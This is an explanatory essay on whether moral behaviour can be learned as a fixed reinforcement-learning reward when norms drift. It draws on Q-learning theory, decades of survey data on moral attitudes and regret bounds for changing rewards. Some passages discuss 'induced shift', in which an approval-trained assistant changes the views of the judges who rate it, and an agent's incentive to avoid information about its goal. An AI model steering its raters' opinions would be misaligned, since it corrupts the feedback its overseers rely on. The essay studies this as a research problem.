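# Moral norms that change, and AI systems that change the people who judge them

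## The claim that morality is a fixed decision problem, and the objection from change

Machine ethics studies how computer systems can behave in morally acceptable ways. For much of the field's history, researchers wrote moral principles in formal logic. Many have since turned to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. According to Knoks and Slavkovik's *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, the reasoning behind this turn is that moral good is one more goal a user can specify, that a designer can express this goal as a reward, and that standard training techniques can then teach the system to pursue it.

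The claim is that morality is a decision problem with a fixed answer. There is a set of situations, a reward for each act in each situation, and a best way of acting that a learner can find. The objection is that the reward changes, which contradicts an assumption of the mathematics. People revise their views about right and wrong, and where the reward comes from their approval, a system that talks to them may be one cause of the revision.

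### An assistant that lives on approval

Suppose a mother asks a chatbot whether it is morally acceptable to read her teenage son's messages. The chatbot can answer yes, no, or that it depends on what she fears, and she gives the answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential choice using five parts. In this example, the states *S* are the situations the assistant can be in, each consisting of the question and the conversation so far. The actions *A* are the answers it can give. The transition probabilities *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) give the chance that answer *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, such as one with a follow-up question. The reward *R*(*s*, *a*) is the rating, say 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. "Markov" means that what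 happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its value from a starting state is the discounted reward that it can expect to collect:

V_π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

An optimal policy has the highest value from every state. A policy is deterministic if it picks one action in each state rather than choosing at random, and stationary if its rule for choosing actions does not change over time. An MDP is also called stationary when its transition probabilities and reward function do not change over time. This is implicit in the usual notation, since *R*(*s*, *a*) has no time variable.

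An approval reward is a reward made from people's ratings, comparisons or reactions, and those people are the judges. Developers of language models mostly use such rewards indirectly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), judges compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers train the assistant against those predictions. Knoks and Slavkovik cite the view that this is becoming the dominant approach. A frozen reward model represents the judges at one time and stays the same throughout the training run, even if the judges change. Stationarity can therefore hold by construction within the run but fail in the population that the model represents.

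### Norms, drift and induced shift

A judge's approval may rest on private conviction or on a social norm, and different things can change each. Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, defines a social norm by four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient. Enough people know of the rule and the kind of situation it covers (contingency). They expect enough others to follow it (empirical expectations). They believe that enough others think they ought to follow it (normative expectations). They prefer to follow it on condition that those expectations hold (conditional preference). In her usage, people can follow a moral rule without these expectations. The same is true of a habit such as brushing her teeth, which she does whether or not she expects anyone else to.

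A social norm depends on people's expectations, so it can exist even where nobody visibly obeys it. Bicchieri takes an example from Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and put them in debt. The norm of reciprocity still shaped their behaviour, though they avoided every occasion to follow it. On the same account, a norm can weaken without anyone giving up a private conviction, if people come to think that others have stopped caring about it. An AI assistant that tells many users "most people now accept this" influences those beliefs, whether or not the statement was true when first made.

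*Norm drift* is change in what the judges approve of that would happen even without the system, while *induced shift* is change that the system's behaviour causes. Both replace the fixed reward *R*(*s*, *a*) with a time-dependent reward *R*ₜ(*s*, *a*), but *R*ₜ depends on the assistant's answers up to *t* only under induced shift. A log of ratings alone is not enough to tell them apart. If approval of "you may not read his messages" climbs from 20 to 70 per cent over a decade, parents may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the assistant, or its answers may have persuaded them. To find out which happened, one has to know the inaction baseline, which is how the same judges would have changed if the system had done nothing.

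### The argument for an "objective ethic"

Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho (2023), in *From computational ethics to morality*, defend the view that morality is a fixed decision problem with unusually explicit mathematics. They aim to explain human morality and say they are not proposing a design for machines. In their model, the agent is a person, the environment is the world as that person perceives it, and a policy represents an ethical guideline of the form "in situation *s*, do *a*". But the theorems do not depend on who the agent is, so if the argument works for people, it also provides a target that a machine could learn.

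They first assume that an MDP with finitely many states, finitely many actions and a bounded reward can approximate the world a person acts in. They call the reward bounded because the brain does not handle infinite quantities of dopamine. To support the assumption about states, they suggest that people work with a partial description of the world and adapt it as they go.

Under those conditions, a theorem in Martin Puterman's textbook on MDPs shows that every infinite-horizon problem with discounting has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. The paper takes this to mean that once someone has specified the states, acts and reward of an ethical problem, there is always an ethical course of action, which is the optimal one.

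Existence would be of little use if nobody could find the policy. Here they rely on Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, who proved that a simple procedure of trial and error converges. Let Q∗(*s*, *a*) be the expected discounted reward for doing *a* in *s* and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the equation

Q∗(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q∗(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over next states *s′* and the maximum over next actions *a′*. The learner does not know *R* or *P*. It keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action, and after each trial it moves the entry for the pair it has just tried a little way towards what it observed:

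Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. The table converges to Q∗ with probability 1 if rewards are bounded and if, for every state-action pair, the learning rates sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. The agent can then act optimally by picking the action with the highest entry in its current state.

The last piece is the policy gradient theorem of Richard Sutton and colleagues. For policies with adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, it gives a formula that an agent can use to estimate from experience which small adjustment would raise its expected reward. Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho take this to show that people can learn the optimal policy. That overstates the theorem somewhat, because repeated small improvements can lead to a policy that is better than similar policies but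 not the best overall. They conclude that an "objective ethic" exists and that human beings can follow it and learn it through experience.

This argument also has a gap that is unrelated to time. The existence theorem holds for any bounded reward. If an MDP's reward measures kindness, putting a minus sign in front of that reward gives a new MDP that also has an optimal deterministic stationary policy, and that policy selects cruel acts whenever they are available. The paper presents this generality as a strength, stating that its main implications "do not depend on any particular definition of reward". But a result that is true of every reward cannot be used to identify the moral one. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that an act in an MDP is right relative to the reward function whose optimal policy contains it, so calling the act *morally* right requires a reward function that already represents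 morality.

The paper's account of relativism sharpens the difficulty. It explains moral disagreement between individuals or cultures as a difference in reward functions, because people value different things and each reward has its own optimum. Applied to a single culture at two dates, the same explanation yields one "objective ethic" for the earlier date and another for the later, which is the objection from change in the paper's own terms.

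### How common the fixed target is

The idea is older than 2023. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed that an ideal ethical machine should maximise a single "true" ethical utility function that it has to infer. They model this as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives only clues about the state. In their toy problem Cake or Death, which they took from Stuart Armstrong, the agent thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is ethical and that killing people is. Baking a cake is worth 1 if baking is ethical, killing three people is worth 3 if killing is ethical, and the wrong choice earns nothing. Baking at once therefore has an expected value of 0.5, and killing at once 1.5. The agent can also ask a companion which is ethical and follow the answer. Asking doesn't reduce the reward, so this option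 has an expected value of 2 and is the optimal choice. The mathematics works the same way whatever the reward contains, so if the answer is "death", the agent kills.

Abel and colleagues held the target fixed to avoid a problem in Armstrong's earlier formulation. There, the agent maximised a changing estimate of what is ethical, so it could do better by its own standard if it avoided information that would make its goal harder to reach. An objective that "does not change from moment to moment" removes that incentive. But their model also assumes that consulting the companion reveals what is ethical and never alters it, since the world returns to exactly its previous state after the agent asks its question. That assumption is in dispute for an assistant that discusses ethics all day with the people who judge it.

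It is hard to say exactly how much of the field shares the assumption. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) narrowed 605 search results to a sample that they give as 62 papers in one place and 48 in another. By their classification, 22 papers produce ethical behaviour by modifying the reward function, far more than modify any other component. They have no category for rewards that change over time, so the review does not show how many papers use fixed rewards. They address the matter only once, when they recommend that algorithms "evolve with changing times". The lack of such a category is weak evidence that few papers would have belonged in it.

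Even work that takes moral disagreement seriously tends to treat it as fixed. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) gives an agent several moral theories, each with its own analogue of a reward function and a credence, or degree of belief. The agent chooses each action by what is in effect a vote among the theories, weighted by credence. The credences are "set and fixed" by the designer or by a survey of stakeholders, and Ecoffet and Lehman leave agents that revise their own credences to future research.

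### What each theorem assumes about time

Suppose that for five years 80 per cent of users approve when the assistant tells the mother she may read the messages, and 20 per cent approve when it tells her she may not. For the next five years the figures are 30 and 70. A stationary policy must give the same answer throughout. "You may" averages 55 per cent approval over the decade and "you may not" averages 45. A policy that switches halfway averages 75. The existence theorem fails here because the best policy, though it still exists, depends on the date as well as the question, and no stationary policy matches it.

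The convergence proof for Q-learning depends more deeply on stationarity. Watkins and Dayan assume that the average reward depends only on the state and the action, and that the transitions follow one fixed law. They imagine each trial written on a card and the cards stacked in a deck in the order of the trials. Replaying cards from the deck defines an artificial decision process, and the learner's table always holds the exact optimal values for that process. As the deck grows, its averages approach those of the real process, so the table approaches Q∗. If the reward changes while the deck is growing, the cards come from different processes, and the deck's averages need not converge to those of any of them.

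The conditions on the learning rate add to the problem. For the squares of the steps to have a finite sum, the steps must shrink towards zero, so new observations count for less and less. In the simplest case, where only immediate approval matters and the *n*-th trial of an answer gets a step of about 1/*n*, each entry in the table is a plain average of all past ratings. If the assistant collects 1,000 ratings of each answer before the norm changes and 1,000 of each afterwards, its estimates are 0.55 for "you may" and 0.45 for "you may not", and it still prefers the outdated answer. The estimates become equal only when each answer has received 1,500 ratings since the change. A single change only delays the learner, because the world is then stationary again and the theorem applies, but continual change leaves it permanently behind. An engineer can keep the step size constant so that the estimates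 follow the judges, but then the squares no longer have a finite sum and the guarantee no longer holds.

The policy gradient theorem, as Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho state it, assumes that under any given policy the process settles into a long-run distribution over states, and that this distribution does not depend on the starting state. If norms keep drifting, the process never settles. Induced shift can violate the second assumption, because the long-run distribution depends on the starting state if the assistant's answers can push a community into either of two self-sustaining norms.

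### Survival as the reward

Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho have a good reply to much of this, which is that the reward could be survival instead of approval. They take this suggestion from evolutionary ethics, which tries to explain morality by natural selection, and argue that for humanity as a whole there is an objective policy that maximises the chances of human survival. A reward of 1 for every year in which humanity exists and 0 thereafter is the same function in every century, even if opinions about parental snooping change.

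The reward function *R* is now fixed, but stationarity also requires fixed transition probabilities *P*, and the survival value of an act depends on what other people do. Bicchieri imagines asking a habitually honest man whether he would keep telling the truth if he found that people systematically lie. He may well reply that it would be stupid, since it would put him at an obvious disadvantage. Traffic rules are a simpler example, because the safe side of the road to drive on is the side that others use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* surveys a tradition in which philosophers model norms in general this way, as equilibria of games that self-fulfilling expectations keep in place. When the expectations move to a different equilibrium, the same act in the same situation has different consequences, so *P* changes even though the survival reward keeps *R* fixed.

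A defender could answer that at the level of humanity there are no "other people". If the agent is the whole species, everyone's conduct is part of the action and none of it is part of the environment. An optimum then exists, but it is a joint plan for eight billion people, which does not tell any one of them what to do when the rest ignore their parts. Abel and colleagues list how an ethical agent should act when others are not acting ethically as one of the problems their framework leaves open.

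Learning also becomes much harder when the reward is survival. Learning by trial and error requires making errors, and the errors that matter most for human survival end the series of trials. The convergence theorem does cover processes with states that have no exit, but only because the learner can be returned to the start for another episode. This is possible for a program in a simulator but not for humanity. Whether morality is about survival at all is a separate question for the debate between moral realists and relativists, and the theory of MDPs does not bear on it.

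### Putting the norms into the state

A more general reply keeps the framework for any reward. If the right answer depends on current norms, the state can include them, so that *s* becomes a pair (*s*, *n*), where *n* describes the norms in force. The reward *R*((*s*, *n*), *a*) no longer needs a date, because the date mattered only through *n*. Drift becomes a transition from one *n* to another that happens whatever the assistant does, and induced shift becomes a transition whose probability depends on the assistant's answers. In the example, the policy "say *you may* under the old norm and *you may not* under the new one" is stationary on the enlarged states and earns the full 75 per cent.

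As a point about existence the reply succeeds. Provided that *n* takes finitely many values and captures everything about the past that affects the future, the Markov property returns, and an optimal deterministic stationary policy with it. An objector who says that changing norms *cannot* be modelled as an MDP is wrong. (The enlargement does not settle whose approval the reward should record, that of the judges as they are or of the judges as the system will have made them.)

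Enlarging the states makes learning harder. Watkins and Dayan say the most important condition of their theorem is that the learner try every action in every state infinitely often, and that under the theorem's conditions no method could be guaranteed to find an optimal policy with less. Questions about teenagers' messages recur daily, so with the original states the condition is at least a fair idealisation. With the enlarged states, the assistant must meet each question infinitely often under each configuration of norms, but the moral outlook of a given country in a given decade occurs only once. In the image of the deck, most pairs of state and action have no card, so a search for one ends at the bottom of the deck, with the initial value the designer chose before learning began. The learner therefore has only the designer's first guess about how to act under norms that have not yet arisen.

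Even a crude description of a society's norms allows a discouraging number of configurations. Let *n* record only whether a society approves or disapproves of each of thirty practices. That gives 2³⁰ configurations, a little over a billion, and a society that moved to a new one every day would need almost three million years to pass through them all once. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) reaches a similar conclusion using complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible because of intractability, and he includes dynamic environments and learning among its sources.

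A description of norm states detailed enough to be Markov tends not to repeat. A coarser description, such as the percentage of people who approve of a practice, may recur, but it loses the Markov property that enlarging the state was meant to restore, because 50 per cent approval on the way up has a different future from 50 per cent on the way down.

The more promising response is to generalise across states. A neural network applies what it learns in one state to similar states instead of keeping a separate entry for each, and it might learn how norms change as well as what they are. This may work tolerably in practice, but the theorem covers only look-up tables, and Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations. The approach also assumes that future changes in norms will resemble past ones.

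A stationary model may still be a good approximation over a short period. If an assistant collects a million ratings a week and the norm on some question moves by a point a year, the error from treating the norm as fixed will be small, and a developer who retrains every few months may never notice it. How much the objection matters in practice therefore depends on how fast norms move compared with how fast the system learns. For drift, these two speeds are independent, and the speed at which norms move can be looked up in the historical record. For induced shift, they are linked, because a large audience lets an assistant learn its judges' views quickly and also gives it more opportunity to change them.

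## Surveys and texts: how fast moral norms have changed

The clearest record of norm drift comes from surveys that ask a new sample of people the same question every year or two. Most of the years they cover came before people consulted AI assistants, so the surveys mostly show how norms drift without the influence of those assistants.

The longest American series comes from the General Social Survey (GSS), which NORC at the University of Chicago has run since 1972. Respondents say whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all. *Trends in Public Attitudes about Sexual Morality* (Smith and Son 2013) reports that 70.0 per cent of Americans answered "always wrong" in 1973 and 75.6 per cent in 1987. The figure was still 72.6 per cent in 1991, then fell to 62.5 in 1993 and 43.4 in 2012. It was about 28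 per cent in 2022, based on the raw counts in the GSS's *homosex* table. The data scientist Allen Downey follows the series to 2024 in *Sexual morality* and finds that opposition has risen a little since 2020.

Gallup offers only two main answers, "morally acceptable" and "morally wrong". The share calling gay or lesbian relations acceptable rose from 40 per cent in 2001 to 71 in 2022, fell to 64 a year later and stood at 62 in May 2026 (Gallup, *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak*, 2026). During their long periods of change, both series moved by roughly one and a half points a year. The pace was only a little slower in some other countries. Between 2002 and 2019, the share of people who say society should accept homosexuality rose by 21 points in South Africa and 19 in South Korea (Poushter and Kent, *The Global Divide on Homosexuality Persists*, 2020).

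Adultery is the standard example of a stable norm, though disapproval has grown somewhat. The share of GSS respondents who call it "always wrong" rose from 69.3 per cent in 1973 to 80.8 in 2012. The share who call it either "always wrong" or "almost always wrong" rose from 84.0 to 91.9 per cent. Downey uses this wider measure and concludes that it has barely changed in more than fifty years. Gallup found that 7 per cent of Americans thought affairs acceptable in 2001 and 8 per cent in 2025.

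Moral views that have been stable for decades can still change. In 1986, 66.0 per cent of respondents to the General Social Survey (GSS) said that sex between 14- to 16-year-olds was always wrong, and in 2012 the figure was 66.3. Counts in the GSS's *teensex* table imply about 58 per cent in 2018, 45 in 2021 and 48 in 2024. Part of the drop after 2018 may be due to a change in survey method, since people may admit online what they would not tell an interviewer. The GSS had relied on in-person interviews, and the 2021 counts are the first to include people who skipped the question on the web. But the decline began before that change, and a designer who sorted moral questions into fixed and changing ones in 2012 would have wrongly classed this one as fixed.

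### What these speeds mean for a system that retrains

If opinion shifts by one and a half points a year, a reward model built from six-month-old ratings is out of date by less than one point. A poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points. Even the fastest changes in these series, the ten-point fall in the GSS between 1991 and 1993 and Gallup's seven-point fall between 2022 and 2023, were about three points per half-year. An assistant that gave whichever of the two extreme GSS answers was more popular would have changed its verdict on same-sex relations once in half a century, between the 2012 and 2014 surveys.

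So drift on questions like these causes a small error for a developer who keeps collecting fresh ratings. The error is larger if the developer reuses old ratings, roughly seven points for a five-year-old dataset.

The way a question is asked can matter far more. When the Pew Research Center (2026) let Americans answer that something is "not a moral issue", 21 per cent called having an abortion morally acceptable, 31 per cent said it was not a moral issue and 47 per cent said it was wrong. In the same spring, Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reported 49 per cent for "acceptable" and 41 per cent for "wrong". The 28-point gap in "acceptable" answers is about as large as the change produced by two decades of rapid drift, and it comes largely from the list of answers. A thumbs-up button also offers a short list of answers, so a developer who redesigns it could easily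 mistake the result for a change in morals.

These series also cover few moral questions. Gallup tracks 20 behaviours, most of them concerning sex, family, medicine or animals, while people ask assistants about thousands of everyday matters, such as whether a mother may read her son's messages. Pollsters chose their questions partly because the public was already arguing about them. Opinion on contested questions probably changes faster than opinion on the average moral question, although nobody can check this for questions that no pollster has asked.

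### Changed minds and new generations

A population's average view can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose half of all adults belong to an older generation, 80 per cent of whom think a practice is wrong, and half belong to a younger generation, 40 per cent of whom do. Overall, 60 per cent disapprove. Once the older generation has died and a new one of the same size has replaced it, in which 20 per cent disapprove, the overall figure is 30 per cent. Analysts call differences between people born at different times cohort effects. They call a change across all generations at once a period effect.

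Repeated surveys make it possible to estimate both, because they sample people born in the same year at many different dates. But a person's age equals the survey year minus the birth year, so the data alone cannot show how much of a change is due to ageing, and every method has to assume something about one of the three. Downey's model has a component for each birth year and one for each survey year, but none for age. To isolate the cohort effect, he simulates what the results would have been if every cohort had answered in every wave.

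By his estimate, opposition to premarital sex fell from about 47 per cent in 1972 to about 20 per cent in 2024, mostly through generational replacement. More than 70 per cent of people born in 1900 were opposed, compared with close to 10 per cent of those born in the 2000s, while the period effect spans only about 8 points. Same-sex relations show by far the largest period effect of his four items. Keleher and Smith studied the same GSS question up to 2004 and also found that generational replacement and period effects both contributed substantially.

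The age gaps fit this account. Smith and Son report that in 2012, adults under 35 were 31.2 points more permissive than those over 65 about same-sex relations, but 0.9 points less permissive about adultery. When young and old agree, the average stays the same as older people die and younger people reach adulthood.

Replacement also changes average opinion slowly. If adult life lasts about sixty years, roughly one adult in sixty leaves the population each year. Even when newcomers are 60 points less opposed than the people they replace, average opposition then falls by only one point a year. The GSS drop of ten points in two years is much too fast for replacement alone to explain, so many living people must have changed their answers, though not necessarily their minds. On Bicchieri's account of social norms, someone who senses that opinion has turned may give an interviewer the newly respectable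 answer while still privately disapproving. Neither an attitude survey nor an approval reward can distinguish this from a real change of mind.

Panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, show how often people permanently change their views. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two models. In the first, people actively update their beliefs, so their latest answer best predicts their next. In the second, early experience settles a disposition and answers vary around it, so an older answer predicts the next as well as a recent one does. Across 183 items from GSS panels between 2006 and 2014, the pattern was complex but somewhat closer to the second model. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) disputes how settled these dispositions are. It uses six panels that ran for much longer, and its model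 allows for both early imprinting and lasting change after major life transitions.

A developer who hires a panel of judges in 2020 and consults them every three months will detect period effects but miss cohort replacement entirely, because no eighteen-year-olds join the panel. Retraining tracks that part of drift only if the developer also recruits new judges. Cohort replacement doesn't affect an assistant that learns from a single adult user. If dispositions are mostly settled, that user's reward function is close to stationary for years at a time, and a large, lasting shift after the assistant arrives would be unusual enough to need explaining.

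### Forecasting drift

A developer who could predict how norms will change would not have to wait for new ratings, but even forecasts based on generational replacement can mislead. These look like the safest kind, because tomorrow's older adults have already answered the survey. When Gallup's figure for acceptance of same-sex relations fell from 71 to 64 per cent in 2023, Downey, in *Backlash of Homophobia?*, used this reasoning and the historical observation that moral circles seldom shrink for long to predict a substantially higher figure the following year. It stayed at about 64 per cent, and three years on it is 62. Replacement continued in those years, but something else outweighed it. Gallup finds most of the decline among Republicans, whose acceptance fell 21 points from its 2022 high to 35 per cent, while Democrats' acceptance hardly changed.

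A theory of why opinions change might do better than a trend line. The best-developed candidate comes from a group led by the economist Pontus Strimling. Jansson, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) start from the observation that liberals respond mainly to arguments about harm and fairness, while conservatives respond to these and also to arguments from authority, loyalty and purity. An argument about harm can therefore persuade more people than an argument about purity. In their formal model of opinion dynamics, a position with better harm and fairness arguments than its rival gains ground among both liberals and conservatives, and the larger its advantage, the faster it gains.

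Researchers at Stockholm University illustrate this with same-sex marriage, where the arguments in favour rest on fairness and those against rest on authority and purity. Euthanasia and a ban on pornography have strong arguments on both sides, so opinion on them moves slowly. The researchers studied 74 issues and report that the measure predicts both the direction and speed of change. That is a good result for a theory with essentially one variable, but these changes had already happened, and explaining a known trend is easier than predicting a new one.

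The group has tried to address this problem. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) recorded their predictions before the next GSS data came out and added forecasts up to 2030. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) designed a preregistered test, with the analysis fixed in advance, on 33 issues with trend data from 94 societies. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, studied the mechanism by giving 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. Such an experiment can show whether an argument changes people's views at the time, but it can't by itself establish the much bigger claim that such arguments drive decades of change.

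The recent Republican figures fit the theory poorly. On gay rights, its main example, the theory predicts that conservatives will follow liberals in the same direction, only later, but the parties have moved apart for four years. A defender could reply that four years is a brief interruption in a change that takes decades, or that opponents have found new arguments about harm, which would change the balance that the theory measures. The second reply would save the theory but weaken its forecasts, which would then depend on predicting which arguments people will invent. Strimling himself told Nautilus that the process cannot work unless people discuss the issue.

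Some changes may also be inherently abrupt. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, software paired members at random and showed each pair a face to name. They earned money if they both typed the same name and lost money if they didn't. After a group had settled on one name, the experimenters introduced confederates who always typed a different one. The old name survived when confederates made up less than about a quarter of the group. At around 25 per cent, most of the others switched too, and in one case adding a single confederate was enough to change the outcome.

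A face's name has no moral weight, and the players were paid to agree, so the experiment provides little evidence about private convictions. It is relevant to norms that people follow because they expect others to. The threshold should vary with the setting, for instance with how much people lose by failing to coordinate, so the 25 per cent figure can't be assumed to hold in real societies. Extrapolating from current behaviour is still risky, because a group with a committed minority of 20 per cent looks as settled as one with no dissenters. A forecaster who sees only how most people behave cannot tell that a few more dissenters would overturn the norm.

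### Moral change in old texts

Survey data go back about fifty years. To study earlier norms, researchers need texts, and two projects have used language models to identify moral change in them.

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020) built the first, *The Moral Choice Machine*. It uses a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with related meanings lie close together. The researchers enter a question such as "Should I kill people?" and measure how close it lies to "Yes, I should" and to "No, I should not". The act's score is the difference between the two, averaged over several phrasings. The score depends on context, so killing time scores higher than killing people. The researchers retrained the encoder on books and news from different periods between 1510 and 2009 and compared the scores. In news from the late 1980s and the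 1990s, for example, getting married and becoming a good parent scored very high. In news from 2008 and 2009, both scores were lower but still positive, and the scores for going to work and to school had risen.

Such a score reflects which words appear near each other in print. The score for marriage could fall because people came to value it less, or because newspapers ran fewer wedding announcements and more stories about divorce law. Older texts also come from a narrower group of writers. Few women, servants or labourers published books in the sixteenth century, so a score from that period reflects the outlook of a literate minority and its printers. The method is also now dated. Schramowski and colleagues went on to look for a "moral direction" inside larger pretrained models in 2022, and today a researcher can ask a chatbot for its verdict and its reasons.

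*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well AI systems handle drift. It uses 18 language models trained on texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century, with each century's models standing in for its people as judges. There are three tasks. In the first, a system has to keep up with the judges' changing values. In the second, it has to predict the values of a century it has not yet seen. In the third, the system's outputs also affect the judges, which is a small-scale version of induced shift. A method that learns one fixed set of preferences cannot attempt these tasks, and the paper provides simple baselines that keep updating or extrapolate from past change.

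*ProgressGym* frames the problem in a way that is a clear advance on treating the target as fixed, but it measures drift coarsely. Each step is a hundred years, while a developer retrains within months, and a method that copes with the change from the seventeenth century to the eighteenth may not help with a seven-point dip in a single year. The stand-in judges may also retain some modern attitudes, because the researchers made them by training modern pretrained models on old texts. Members of the same team took up the two-way task in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which studies what happens when people learn their opinions from models that learned them from people.

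## Mathematical results on moving targets

The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes that the reward function stays fixed. Learning theory also has guarantees for changing rewards, but they all assume some limit on the change. Under drift, where the target moves independently of the system, they assume a limit on the total movement. The limit for induced shift, where the system causes the movement, is on how strongly the target responds to the system's actions.

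### Regret against the best answer of the day

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. In each round, a learner picks one of *K* options, called arms, and receives a random reward between 0 and 1. When the mother asks about her son's messages, the arms are the possible answers and the reward is her rating.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let every arm's expected reward change at any time but limit the total change. The largest change in any arm's expected reward in each round, summed over all *T* rounds, must not exceed a variation budget *V*. In the earlier example, approval of each answer changed by 50 points when opinion on the mother's question reversed. This adds 0.5 to the sum, whether the reversal happens overnight or over ten years.

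They measure performance by dynamic regret, the gap between the learner's expected reward and that of an oracle that always knows which arm is currently best:

dynamic regret = Σ (best expected reward in round t − expected reward of the arm chosen in round t)

How well a learner appears to do depends on what it is compared with. In the same example, a learner could match the best single answer and still average 20 points less approval than the oracle.

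Besbes and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee a dynamic regret below the order of (*KV*)^(1/3) *T*^(2/3), and construct a learner that achieves this rate up to a factor logarithmic in *K*. Its average regret per round is about (*KV*/*T*)^(1/3), which shrinks towards zero as long as the budget *V* grows more slowly than the number of rounds *T*. With stationary rewards, known methods achieve a total regret of the order of √*T*.

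The proof of the lower bound shows where the exponents come from. It uses two arms and divides the *T* rounds into batches of length *B*. In each batch, one arm has an expected reward of ½ + *g* and the other ½, with the better arm chosen by a coin toss at the start. Telling the arms apart takes about 1/*g*² trials. If *g* is about 1/√*B*, the batch ends before the learner can reliably find the better arm, so it loses an amount of order *g* per round. There are *T*/*B* batches, and each new batch uses at most *g* of the budget *V*, so *gT*/*B* can be as large as *V*. Setting the two equal gives a *B* of about (*T*/*V*)^(2/3), and the total loss *gT* is then of order *V*^(1/3) *T*^(2/3).

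This construction also shows why no guarantee holds when change is unlimited. If the budget grows in proportion to *T*, batch length and loss per round stay constant however long the learner runs. In the extreme case, a coin toss before every question decides which answer the judges will approve. The oracle always gives that answer, while every learner gives it half the time, regardless of how much data it has.

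Moral approval is unlikely to behave like this. The share of people who approve of an answer lies between 0 and 1, so a norm that drifts in one direction uses at most one unit of budget, however long the drift lasts. Only a norm that keeps reversing can use a budget proportional to time. The guarantee is therefore informative for a single question that many people ask, but weaker for an assistant that faces thousands of rarely asked questions, because *T* counts only the ratings relevant to the question being asked.

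Full reinforcement learning problems add states and transitions, which may also change. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) studies MDPs that run indefinitely. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) compares methods and lists the regret of the 2020 paper's approach as of order *V*^(1/4) *T*^(3/4) + √*T* if the learner knows *V* in advance, and *V*^(1/4) *T*^(3/4) + *T*^(3/4) if it does not. Nobody knows in advance how much a society's morals will change, so a method that needs *V* is of limited use here.

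Wei and Luo remove the requirement in most settings. Their method runs several copies of an algorithm designed for a stationary world, each scheduled for a different length of time. At any moment the copy with the shortest schedule makes the decision. Short runs detect large changes quickly, and long runs detect changes too small to show up in a few rounds. The regret is of order √(*LT*) or *V*^(1/3) *T*^(2/3) + √*T*, whichever is smaller, where *L* is one more than the number of times the world changes. For MDPs that run indefinitely, the learner must still know either *L* and *V* or a bound on how long it can take to get from one state to another.

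Suppose a norm changes once, by 0.5, during a million ratings. Then, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, √(*LT*) is about 1,400 and *V*^(1/3) *T*^(2/3) is about 7,900. Simpler methods do worse here. Wei and Luo report that restarting at fixed intervals, keeping a fixed window of recent data and discounting old data at a fixed rate achieve at best *L*^(1/3) *T*^(2/3), or about 12,600. However, *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that versions of the same three methods achieve the best possible order for bandits when the only limit on change is the budget *V*. A fixed retraining schedule is therefore reasonable for gradual drift, but it wastes data when a norm stays the same for decades and then shifts abruptly.

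### How much old data to keep

A developer who trains a reward model on past ratings has to decide how far back to go. Besbes and colleagues describe this as a tension between remembering and forgetting. Using more ratings averages out more noise, but older ratings come from judges who have since changed.

Suppose the judges' average score for an answer drifts by 0.01 a month, the developer collects 100 ratings a month, and individual ratings scatter around the average with a variance of 1. The developer estimates the current score by averaging all ratings from the last *w* months. These ratings are *w*/2 months old on average, so the estimate lags behind by 0.005*w*. The window contains 100*w* ratings, so the variance of their average is 1/(100*w*). The mean squared error is the square of the lag plus this variance:

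MSE(w) = (0.005w)² + 1/(100w)

The MSE is lowest when *w*³ = 200, at about 5.8 months, where the typical error (the square root of the MSE) is 0.051. Using only the last month's ratings roughly doubles this error to 0.10, almost all of it noise. Using five years of ratings raises it to 0.30, almost all of it lag. If drift triples to 0.03 a month, the best window shrinks to about 2.8 months and the typical error rises to 0.073. A developer who didn't notice the faster drift and kept the 5.8-month window would have a typical error of 0.097.

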